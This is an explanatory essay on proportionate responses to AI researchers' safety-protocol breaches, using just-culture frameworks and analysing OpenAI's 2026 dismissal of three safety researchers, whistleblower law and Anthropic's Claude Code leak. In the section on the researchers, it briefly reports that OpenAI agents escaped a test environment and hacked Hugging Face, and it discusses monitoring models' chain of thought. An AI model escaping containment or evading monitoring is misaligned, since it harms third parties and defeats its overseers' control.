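# Responding Proportionately When AI Researchers Breach Safety Protocols

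## Kinds of breach and kinds of response

Companies that build advanced AI systems have written safety and security rules on who may see a model's inner workings, which tests must come before a training run, and who must approve a change. A breach is an act or omission by a staff member that breaks one of these rules, regardless of intent or outcome.

The lab then has to respond without being too lenient or too harsh. Staff learn that the rules are optional if managers let small breaches pass. But harsh punishment for small breaches teaches them to keep quiet about their mistakes, and the lab loses the reports it needs to find weak spots before something serious happens. Hospitals, airlines, railways and nuclear sites have dealt with this problem for decades, so most of the vocabulary and most of the evidence come from them.

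An AI researcher can break at least five kinds of rules. Information handling rules protect secrets such as training methods, and a researcher might break them by pasting unreleased results into a personal notes app. Access rules limit who can use sensitive systems, and a researcher breaks them by lending a colleague a login. Evaluation rules may require a lab to test for dangerous abilities before a large training run, and someone may start the run on Friday when the tests won't finish until Monday. Monitoring rules require a log of what a model does during an experiment, and an engineer may turn off logging because it slows the work. Review rules require a second person to approve changes to important code, and a programmer in a hurry may make a change without that approval.

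A manager can infer little about why someone broke a rule from knowing which rule it was. The engineer with the missing log may have forgotten to turn logging on, may belong to a team where nobody turns it on, or may have wanted to hide the experiment. Safety researchers have built several schemes for telling such cases apart.

### Reason's decision tree

*Engineering a Safety Culture*, by the psychologist James Reason (1997), sorts unsafe acts by what the person intended. In a slip or lapse, the person has a sound plan but does something else or forgets a step. In a mistake, the person carries out the plan, but the plan is wrong. In a violation, the person deliberately breaks a rule. In medical examples from *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (Reason, 2008), a doctor who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a junior doctor who does not know that kidney patients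 need an adjusted dose has made a mistake.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes most violations as well-meaning attempts to get the job done efficiently, often with badly designed equipment or tasks. It also warns that people often misread errors caused by poor training as violations. An AI lab could easily make this mistake, because an access log looks the same whether a new employee ignored a rule about personal devices or had never heard of it.

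Reason turned these distinctions into a decision tree for judging how much blame an unsafe act deserves. An investigator takes each act separately and asks:

1. Did the person intend both the act and its consequences? If so, the case is one of sabotage or something close to it, and probably beyond what the organisation can handle internally.
2. Was the person under the influence of an unauthorised substance? If so, a medical reason for taking it lessens the blame.
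3. Was the person knowingly violating safe operating procedures? If so, the investigator asks whether the procedures were available, workable, intelligible and correct. Where they were, the act may be a reckless violation. Where they were not, the system induced it.
4. Would a comparable colleague probably have done the same? If so, the error is blameless, although a history of unsafe acts may call for training or counselling. If not, the investigator looks for gaps in the person's training, selection or experience. Such gaps make the error largely the system's fault, and without them it may be negligent.

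The second question is harder than it looks. In 1975 the co-pilot of a Boeing 747 descending towards Nairobi misheard an altitude and set the autopilot to level out about 300 feet below the airfield. The captain recovered in time. The co-pilot had been taking unauthorised drugs for a tapeworm, and their side effects included drowsiness. Reason thought this reprehensible, but less so than recreational drug use.

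He reserved very severe sanctions for malevolent damage and for dangerous drug or alcohol use without mitigating circumstances. Below these he placed a grey area of possible recklessness and possible negligence, which needs careful judgement. He considered everything else blameless, and estimated from his experience of hazardous industries that this was perhaps 90 per cent of unsafe acts or more. Nobody has shown that this figure holds in an AI lab.

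Reason argued that organisations should still blame people in some cases, because a blanket amnesty would lack credibility with the workforce and offend natural justice. He wanted a just culture, in which the response matches the person's choices and not the harm that followed. Organisations now use versions of his tree. Network Rail's *A Guide to Using the Fair Culture Flowchart* takes railway investigators through tests of deliberate harm, foresight, substitution and personal history, and NHS Improvement based a similar guide for English hospitals on Reason's work.

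### Marx's three categories

Reason designed his tree for acts that had contributed to an accident or a serious near miss. A breach at an AI lab may be discovered when nothing has gone wrong, and for such cases the categories of David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, are easier to use. According to PSNet's *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2017), Marx's 2001 primer for hospital executives covered four categories: human error, negligence, reckless conduct and knowing violations. By the time of PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he was using three, which he explained with examples from driving and hospitals.

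Human error is an unintended slip, lapse or misjudgement, such as drifting over the speed limit without noticing. At-risk behaviour is taking a shortcut on purpose, either without seeing the risk or believing it is justified. In Marx's example, a nurse skips the second identity check because she knows who her patient is. Reckless behaviour is consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustified risk, such as by driving drunk.

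ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior Are Key* sets out a response to each category for hospitals. After a human error, managers console the person and redesign the system, because discipline cannot deter unintended mistakes. When someone has taken a shortcut, managers coach them by talking through the risk, finding out why the shortcut was attractive and removing the reason. Just repeating the rule does little good, since the person usually knows it already. Only reckless behaviour calls for punishment.

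The boundary between the second and third categories is the difficult one. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, considers a violation reckless only if the person consciously disregarded a known and serious risk. Many employers treat every knowing violation of policy as reckless, but ECRI holds that most people who knowingly break a rule think they are acting safely. ECRI's test is awkward for AI labs because some security rules guard against threats that an individual researcher cannot see, such as a foreign intelligence service piecing together small leaks. A researcher may break such a rule in good faith and still do great damage. On Marx's scheme, the right response is coaching if the lab had never properly explained the threat, but the same act begins to look reckless once the lab has done so.

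Marx accepts that the boundary moves. He says some violations are the right thing to do, because no rule fits every circumstance. A hospital may also declare that skipping the "time out", a pause before surgery to check the patient and the procedure, is reckless. But it must then act on every case, because staff will test whether it means what it says, and if it ignores violations, skipping the pause will gradually go back to being merely at-risk. This is somewhat circular, since what counts as reckless depends partly on what management has been willing to enforce. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker also objected, in remarks published by the Flight Safety Foundation, that somebody must have the power to assign the categories.

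### The substitution test

The fourth question in Reason's tree comes from Neil Johnston and is probably the part of the scheme a manager can use most quickly. The manager imagines replacing the person with someone of comparable training and experience who sees events as they looked at the time, and asks whether the replacement would have behaved differently. Reason also suggests asking real colleagues whether they could be sure they would not have done the same.

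Suppose a researcher launches a training run before the required evaluation has finished. The launch page showed a green tick, but it was for last week's version of the model. The manager shows the page to three colleagues and asks what they would have done next. If all three would have launched, blaming the researcher isn't useful and the lab should fix the page. The researcher fails the test if all three would have opened the evaluation report first, because everyone knows the tick is unreliable.

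Failing the test does not settle who is at fault, though. Reason's example is the technician whose faulty wiring of a signal box contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster in London in 1988. A properly trained colleague would not have worked as he did, but the technician was largely self-taught and had picked up bad habits without adequate supervision. The inquiry described him as hardworking and highly motivated. Reason put the fault mainly with the system. The manager at the lab likewise still has to find out whether anyone had told the researcher about the tick.

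### Outcome bias

Under all of these schemes, the investigator has to judge the choice and ignore its result, which people find very hard. They tend to judge a decision more harshly because it happened to end badly, which is called outcome bias. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) provides the classic evidence for this, from five experiments.

In Baron and Hershey's first study, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, the gap averaged 0.70.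 Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no, but their ratings still favoured decisions that turned out well.

The other four experiments ruled out alternative explanations. In the second, 41 students rated similar medical cases on a finer scale, and the bias persisted. The third used monetary gambles, where no hidden medical facts could matter. Its 40 students rated taking a gamble more highly when it paid off, and rated declining one more highly when it would have lost. In the fourth, 29 students predicted the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100. Their predictions were about three points lower after a bad result, even though they knew somebody else had carried out the procedure. The fifth involved 111 students, none of whom saw the same case with two different endings. Each said how willing they were to let a fellow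 student choose card decks for them. In one version, the fellow student began with a deck of unknown composition. After a win, 13 became more willing and 1 less willing. After a loss, 3 became more willing and 12 less willing, even though the losing student had reasoned better by switching decks after a bad draw.

Several of these effects are small, and the samples were students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case online with 692 adults, each of whom saw only one ending. The gap was wider, with average ratings of 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Unlike the students of 1988, most of these participants thought that the outcome should count, which should worry anyone running a disciplinary process.

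Baron and Hershey concede that when an evaluator cannot find out what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision, and that punishing according to the severity of the outcome can then make sense as a general rule. This argument is weaker where good records exist. An AI lab can often reconstruct from logs and messages what a researcher saw before acting, so it has less need to infer the quality of the decision from the damage.

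The bias also affects the substitution test. Aiyer and colleagues asked whether most people in the same situation would have gone ahead with the operation. On a five-point scale, the answers averaged 4.04 after a success and 3.78 after a failure. The difference is modest and the analysis was exploratory, but the precaution is easy, so the manager should ask colleagues the question before telling them the outcome.

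### How shortcuts become normal

Outcome bias also makes a shortcut that ends well look like a good decision. Marx calls the resulting attitude in hospitals "no harm, no foul". Repeated often enough, the shortcut becomes something most people in the workplace do. *Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore energy regulator, NOPSEMA, calls this a routine violation.

The best-known study of this kind of drift concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of a booster rocket. The night before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against launching below 53°F. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. A presidential commission concluded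 that NASA managers had broken rules to keep to their schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan also set out to study the case as misconduct, but she writes in *Theorizing disaster* (2004) that she had to give up the idea after finding that the three most controversial "violations" had each followed NASA's procedures. When a shuttle came back with damaged O-rings, engineers treated the damage as a sign of danger, analysed it, and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The next successful flight made that decision a precedent, and the one after that started from the new standard. Vaughan named this gradual process the normalisation of deviance. Formal review did not stop it, because technical arguments that took a full day at the lowest level were cut to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top.

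Vaughan's case is more troubling for a lab because staff were not ignoring written rules. An organisation can reach the same point by approving one exception at a time. The case also shows a weakness in the substitution test. Any engineer from the same team would have accepted the O-ring damage, just as every member of a team that never turns on its logging will pass the test. A pass rightly clears the individual, but the practice will continue unless managers treat that pass as a reason to examine the team.

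### The range of responses

The mildest response is a conversation that is not recorded on file. ECRI firmly distinguishes this kind of coaching from counselling, which often begins the disciplinary process by telling the employee, orally and in writing, what they must do to keep their job. More severe responses are a formal reprimand, loss of access to particular systems, suspension, demotion and dismissal, which OpenAI chose for three safety researchers in 2026. Progressive discipline means applying such sanctions in steps, usually from a warning through suspension to dismissal. Remediation accompanies these sanctions and consists of structured assessment, training and monitoring meant to return a person to safe practice. In the most serious cases, a company may sue over stolen secrets or prosecutors may bring charges.

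The same response can be a precaution or a penalty. Suspending a researcher's access for a week while investigators read the logs protects the lab and implies no finding of guilt, whereas suspending it for a year as punishment is a serious sanction. If managers do not say which they intend, staff will probably assume it is a penalty.

Managers tend to be too sure that the harsher steps change behaviour. Reason complained that much of the research on reward and punishment involved white rats. He summarised what psychologists know about workplaces by saying that prompt rewards work best, prompt punishment has doubtful effects, and delayed punishment does harm by breeding resentment, even among people who were only at risk of it. A fair investigation takes time, so most formal discipline is delayed. He still favoured punishing the few egregious offenders. Front-line staff generally know who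 habitually bends the rules, and seeing those people go unpunished damages morale and the credibility of the rules.

An employer's freedom to choose among these steps depends on the law. Employment in the United States is at will by default, which means either side may end it at any time for any lawful reason. An at-will employer may dismiss someone for a first, trivial breach without showing that the penalty was fair. Under the stricter just-cause standard, common in union contracts, an employer must show a fair and sufficient reason for a sanction. For researchers employed at will, company policy therefore largely determines whether sanctions are proportionate.

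The main limit on that freedom here is the law against retaliation, which means punishing someone for raising a concern or taking part in an investigation. Statutes differ from place to place in which concerns they protect. The hard cases are those where one person has both breached a protocol and raised a concern, for example by copying confidential test results to show a regulator that a model is unsafe. Even if the breach is real, the employer's motive may be to silence the complaint. Colleagues who cannot tell whether the person was punished for the breach or the complaint may keep their own concerns to themselves, which is known as a chilling effect.

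## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

At the end of September or on 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. They replied that the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. Both sides have published accounts, but OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the accounts differ on the facts needed to judge whether dismissal was proportionate.

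### The researchers and their work

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's safety oversight bodies, describes their work at OpenAI. Korbak worked on whether people can monitor a model's reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and a person or a second AI can read this text for signs of a harmful plan. The method fails if the text stops reflecting how the model reaches its answer. Korbak investigated why the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was then the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. OpenAI let METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research,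 examine internal records of the incident, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Balesni joined Apollo Research as a founding member in 2023 to study misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions. At OpenAI he continued this work and helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. He also worked with other companies on commitments to keep their models monitorable.

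Wang led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025. She co-led its work on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety research can catch up. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, 394 of them at OpenAI, signed an open letter calling for such a slowdown.

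Korbak and Balesni's jobs required them to discuss sensitive matters with outsiders, so they could easily have committed a breach in good faith. It is also easy to imagine a motive for retaliation, since limits on models that can't be monitored would rule out some designs and pacing development would delay products. Neither the ease of a breach nor a possible motive is evidence of what happened.

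### From the first report to OpenAI's reply

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. Its sources alleged that the three researchers had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the "individuals mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI confirmed the news to the agency AFP without naming the researchers, according to *OpenAI entlässt drei Sicherheitsforscher* (Cornelißen, 2026). The matter concerned work with an organisation that evaluates AI models, which OpenAI also did not name. A fourth researcher resigned soon afterwards and publicly criticised the company's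 safety culture.

The three researchers said nothing publicly for a week. They had evidently sent OpenAI their letter by 7 October, because a research leader told staff in a memo that day that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. They published the letter on 8 October, and each also posted a personal account of events on X.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The three dismissed researchers feared that the company would use their dismissal as a pretext for backing out, and asked it to keep the promise. They also asked it to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor. Finally, they wanted OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

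OpenAI responded publicly on 9 October. It stood by the dismissals and denied that they were related to raising safety concerns, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reported. It also praised the three researchers for their contributions and willingness to challenge ideas, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, had to commit to monitorability. The two sides therefore profess nearly the same policy but disagree about what the researchers did and which rules applied at the time.

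### The three accusations

In public OpenAI has spoken of the three as a group, but each of them describes a separate conversation and a separate reason.

Korbak says the head of safety called him into a meeting where he learned that the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI told him the reason for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR. He says nobody explained what he had said or done, or when, and that he received nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues argue that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during it, and that he made every effort to follow them as they stood.

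OpenAI says its policies were clear. This disagreement matters because, under Reason's decision tree, knowingly breaking a rule may be reckless only if the rule was available, workable, intelligible and correct. Both claims could be true if OpenAI had a clear general rule about confidential information but was still drafting the rules for letting outsiders into an incident investigation. In that case, it would matter whether anyone had told Korbak how the general rule applied to METR.

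Balesni gives a similar account of his exit call. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies ever sharing. According to the letter, he discussed his work on monitorability with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers throughout, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

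Removing the details shows that Balesni took care, which is a good defence against a charge of recklessness. It is a weaker defence against a charge of breach, because it also shows that he was deciding for himself what counted as sensitive. If OpenAI's procedure left that decision to him, he broke no rule. If it required somebody else to approve each document, careful editing was not enough, and senior people's general support for the project may not have been enough either. Under Marx's scheme, that would probably be at-risk behaviour, which calls for coaching.

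Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason for her dismissal, that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had permission to use the executive's inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed access, she asked the IT department to remove it because she could not do so herself, but IT did not act. The executive's messages appeared unmarked among her own in her inbox. She accidentally clicked on a sensitive one, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove her access.

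If that is accurate, Wang committed a human error that the company had made likely by leaving her access in place, and then reported it promptly, as a safety manager would want. Under ECRI's scheme, managers would console her and fix the inbox. Her account is unusually easy to check, because mail logs would normally show which messages she opened and when, and IT should still have her original request. One opened message followed immediately by her report would fit her account, but dozens opened over several weeks would not. The prompt report counts in her favour, although someone who realises that the system has recorded an access also has a selfish reason to report it.

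The three also deny a rumour that they leaked the material for an article about OpenAI's less monitorable designs, published on 1 September by the technology news site The Information. They argue that the article undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Another rumour concerned a board-level memo that someone had shared. The three say OpenAI never raised this with them, so they had no chance to answer. If the memo played any part in the decision, the company skipped a basic step of a fair investigation.

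### OpenAI's case

OpenAI rests its case on an internal investigation that it calls thorough. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a company statement that the investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told NPR that they had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini. It has also claimed that the investigation uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the three have disclosed. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it cannot do its work without "a high degree of trust".

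If all this is true, the dismissals are easier to defend than the letter suggests. Safety researchers may see incident records, unreleased models and security weaknesses, and no company can check every message they send. Once someone has bypassed the procedures several times, managers have little reason to expect that person to follow them in future. Milder sanctions, such as restricting access, may be less practical than they would be for other staff, because a safety researcher can do little of the job without seeing the models. The three researchers could also answer only the accusations they had heard, so even an honest account from them might be incomplete.

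OpenAI has not said whether "more than once" means that an employee repeated a breach after a warning or that an investigation turned up several old breaches together. The difference matters because repeating a breach after a warning shows that the warning did not work, while a person whose old breaches are found together may have thought all along that the practice was acceptable. Lost trust is also a poor substitute for a named rule. A manager can check whether someone sent a document without approval, but "breach of trust" could equally describe a leader's irritation with an employee who keeps pressing the board about safety.

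As of 9 October, OpenAI had not disclosed which policies the three broke, what the sensitive information was, who received it, how many violations each person committed, or whether a manager had warned any of them beforehand. It may have had good reasons, since details could expose the same sensitive information again, damage the three people's careers or weaken the company's position in a lawsuit. But OpenAI could still have given each of them a private letter naming the rule and the act. Lawyers for at-will employers often advise against such letters because a former employee can use written reasons in court, but this caution leaves people unable to tell whether a dismissal was fair.

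### The claimed chilling effect

Korbak and colleagues worry that the dismissals and the rumours about them are having a chilling effect on the remaining staff. They write that they acted within the working norms of the time, and that if OpenAI now treats last month's normal conduct as grounds for sudden dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Wang warned colleagues on X that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups could be next. OpenAI has said, both publicly and in the internal memo, that it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns.

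That reply could be true and the chilling effect could still be real, because colleagues do not know why the three lost their jobs. A researcher about to send METR a log file will wonder whether Korbak lost his job for doing the same, and if she cannot find out, her safest choice is to send nothing. Wang's case could do more harm, because if her account is right, staff will learn that reporting a mistake within minutes did not save her job, and some will conclude that she should have kept quiet.

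The public evidence for the effect is thin, however. It consists mainly of statements by three dismissed employees, who have an interest in making the claim, and the resignation of a fourth researcher. OpenAI could test for the effect by comparing the number of safety concerns, self-reports and requests to share material outside the company before and after 1 October, and by surveying staff anonymously. A fall in self-reports would be much stronger evidence than a fall in outside contact, which might only mean that staff were taking more care to follow procedure, as discipline is intended to make them do.

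### The dismissals of 2024

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over confidential information before. In April 2024, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, by Woo and Palazzolo, reported that the company had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner belonged to a team working on how to keep AI safe for society. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on the safety team. It was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. The Decoder speculated that it might have been Q*, a secret project on AI reasoning, based only on the fact that their expertise seemed to fit and the company had had no other major leak recently.

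Managers might also have wanted Aschenbrenner out because of office politics unrelated to leaks or safety. He was an ally of the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Altman the previous autumn.

In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he thought was sensitive. He also said that OpenAI had earlier given him a formal warning for giving board members a memo that criticised its security, and that the company told him this memo was why it was dismissing him rather than warning him again. OpenAI denied that the concerns he had raised led to his departure.

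His story closely resembles Balesni's. In both, a safety researcher edited a document, shared it outside the company and later found that managers objected. Two such disputes in two and a half years suggest that OpenAI's managers and safety staff never agreed on what could be shared. But the earlier dispute was public knowledge, so OpenAI can argue that anyone doing safety work there in 2026 could have known that sharing documents with outsiders might get them fired.

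### Telling discipline from retaliation

Outsiders have to infer an employer's motive, and the most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other people who did the same things. Retaliation would be much more likely if colleagues who had never criticised the company sent METR similar material and kept their jobs. OpenAI's explanation would look stronger if it had already dismissed someone in sales for the same kind of sharing. The company does not dismiss everyone who calls for pacing, since 394 of its employees have done so. That is only weak evidence against retaliation, because an employer that wants to silence critics may pick the most prominent ones.

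OpenAI's changing explanations also invite suspicion. The first accounts, on 1 October, concerned work with an outside evaluator, and Korbak says OpenAI gave him his communication with METR as the only reason. By 9 October the company was stressing that the mishandling went further, and its explanation to Forlini did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. These statements are compatible, because the broader finding could include the narrower one, but OpenAI's emphasis moved away from METR while the three were accusing it of firing people for talking to its own auditor. A written investigation report from before the dismissals would show which reasons the company had at the time. METR could say what it received from Korbak, but it declined to comment to NPR.

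Timing is weaker evidence here than in most retaliation disputes. The three raised safety concerns as part of their jobs, so a dismissal in almost any week would have come soon after one. Knowing what prompted the investigation would be more useful. An alert from a security system would support OpenAI, while a complaint from an executive about Balesni's campaign for monitorability would support Balesni, even if the investigators then found real breaches.

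The choice of penalty could also be evidence of motive. Managers who only want to stop a breach would normally consider a warning or reduced access, and there should be some record of that discussion. Arbitrators examine this under the just-cause standard, but an at-will employer does not have to meet that standard. To challenge their dismissal, the three researchers would need to rely on a statute that forbids retaliation.

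### Whistleblower law for AI staff

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report suspected violations of the law. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, added protections for some AI staff from 1 January 2026. From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act.

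| Law | People it protects | Concerns it covers | Who may receive the report | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor Code section 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | Information that an employee reasonably believes discloses a violation of a law or regulation | A government agency, a manager, a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem, or a public body holding an inquiry | Dangers that break no law; reports to journalists or private groups; employers' action over trade secrets |
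| SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act's transparency rules | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem | Other employees and contractors; lesser dangers; reports to journalists or private groups |
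| EU Whistleblower Directive with the AI Act | Workers in a broad sense, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | An internal channel or a public authority; the public only under strict conditions | Dangers that breach no rule; private reports to outside researchers; probably staff employed outside the EU |

SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds listed in the Act, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The Act applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue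 above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, which may be more useful to an ordinary safety researcher. A researcher who reports that the company skipped a test required by its own framework is reporting a violation of the Act, and does not have to show that anyone might die. Because SB 53 is a state law, section 1102.5 should cover the report too.

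Korbak, Wang and Balesni probably all did the kind of work that SB 53 covers. But METR is a private nonprofit, and neither California law lists such a body among the recipients of a protected report. So what Korbak told METR might not give him a claim on its own, even if OpenAI dismissed him purely for that. Balesni's position could be better, because he raised monitorability with executives and board members. But he would have to show that he reasonably believed he was disclosing a specific and substantial danger or a violation of law, and a gradual loss of monitorability may be too diffuse to qualify. Wang disclosed nothing by opening the email, so she would need to point to some other concern she had raised and connect it to her dismissal.

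Trade secrets are a further obstacle. Section 1102.5 does not prevent an employer from acting against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, but it does not cover disclosures to an outside evaluator. The EU directive offers broader protection. Workers who report through the permitted channels are not liable for revealing confidential information, including trade secrets, if they had reasonable grounds to think it necessary to expose the breach.

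The rules on proof favor employees much more. Under both California laws, the employee must show that protected activity was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. California's Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that an employee suing under section 1102.5 need not prove that the employer's stated reason was false. This matters when an employee has committed a real breach and the employer also wants to silence them. If a former OpenAI employee brought such a claim and proved that a protected report had contributed to the decision, the company would have to prove more than the breach. It would have to show that it would have dismissed an employee who had made no report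 for the same breach, and the best proof would be that it had done so before.

The EU directive goes further by requiring the court to presume retaliation once workers show that they made a protected report and then suffered a detriment. The employer then has to prove that it had justified grounds. But each member state applies this through its own law, so a researcher employed in San Francisco probably could not rely on it, even though the AI Act binds OpenAI when it sells in Europe.

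### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported in June that Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, had sued in California state court for wrongful dismissal. He says he complained repeatedly to his supervisors that xAI was failing to prioritise safety while developing its chatbot, Grok. He alleges that the company fired him in September 2025, before he was due to present to its leaders on safety issues.

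Kim took his concerns to his own managers, which Korbak did not need to do in his job with METR. Both California laws recognise managers as recipients of such reports, but SB 53 was not yet in force when xAI dismissed Kim. Under section 1102.5, he would have to show that he reasonably believed he was reporting a violation of a law or regulation. A complaint that a company gives safety too low a priority does not meet that test unless it points to conduct that the law forbids. This leaves a wide gap in protection, because an engineer may see a serious danger long before any legislature has made a rule about it.

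By the time Kim sued, people had used Grok on a large scale to make images that digitally undressed others, causing a global outcry. The scandal may be evidence that Grok lacked safeguards, but it doesn't explain why xAI dismissed him months earlier. Inferring from the scandal that he was right and that xAI had punished him for it would be outcome bias again, this time in the employee's favour.

The timing he alleges is more telling than in the OpenAI case because a presentation to the company's leaders has a specific date. It would support his claim if xAI's managers decided to dismiss him after learning what he planned to present, but would matter much less if they had decided weeks before anyone scheduled the presentation. Unlike an exchange of public statements, a lawsuit allows him to demand the internal messages that would show which came first.

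## How Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI handled other staff lapses

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI each had to explain a failure in which staff had played a part. Press coverage of these cases mentions no sanction against anyone. The companies spoke about their staff in very different ways, and only at xAI is it fairly clear that somebody broke a rule.

### Anthropic and the Claude Code leak

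Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for writing software with AI. On 31 March 2026 the security researcher Chaofan Shou reported that anyone could read the source code of its harness, the program that tells the language model how to use other software and limits what it may do. Anthropic had uploaded the original code to npm, a public registry where developers share software, when it should have uploaded only the finished version that computers run. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) put the leak at around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Somebody posted a copy on the code-sharing site GitHub and other users duplicated it thousands of times, so Anthropic had no real prospect of making the code private again.

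The leak gave competitors a chance to study how one of Anthropic's most popular products works, but it did not include customer data, passwords or the model itself. It came days after the company had left nearly 3,000 other files open to the public, including a draft announcement of its Mythos model.

Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that Anthropic had fired nobody. ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated* quotes him as writing that such a mistake is "never an individual's fault - it's the process, the culture, or the infra[structure]". He traced the leak to a manual step in releasing the software. In another post, quoted in NineTwoThree's *What Claude Code's Leak Revealed About AI Engineering*, he attributed the mistake to the team, writing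 that "we didn't do one of the steps correctly". The team had already improved the automation and planned more changes, including having Claude check the results.

If someone simply got a manual step wrong, this was a human error, and Cherny responded much as ECRI recommends. Anthropic also seems to have avoided outcome bias. The damage was large and embarrassing, but the same mistake on a less interesting product would have gone almost unnoticed.

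Outsiders dispute whether it was a slip. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX who examined the leak for Nolan, thought someone had taken a shortcut that bypassed the normal release safeguards, which Anthropic denied. If Paz is right, the employee's act was probably at-risk behaviour, and managers needed to find out why the shortcut was attractive. Anthropic is better placed to know, since it should have records of the release. Paz also said that Anthropic seemed to lack the multiple checks usual at large companies, which fits poorly with his view that someone had bypassed them.

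Anthropic's denial that anyone bypassed its safeguards clears the employee but reflects badly on the company. If the denial is true, the safeguards were working as designed when half a million lines of source code were released.

Anthropic had a similar leak in February 2025, when an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code. Anthropic withdrew the software and took the code down. A company that blames its process for a mistake has a duty to fix that process. The two leaks may have had different causes, but if the same manual step was responsible both times, Anthropic had 13 months to automate it, and whoever left it manual bears more responsibility than the person who made the mistake in 2026.

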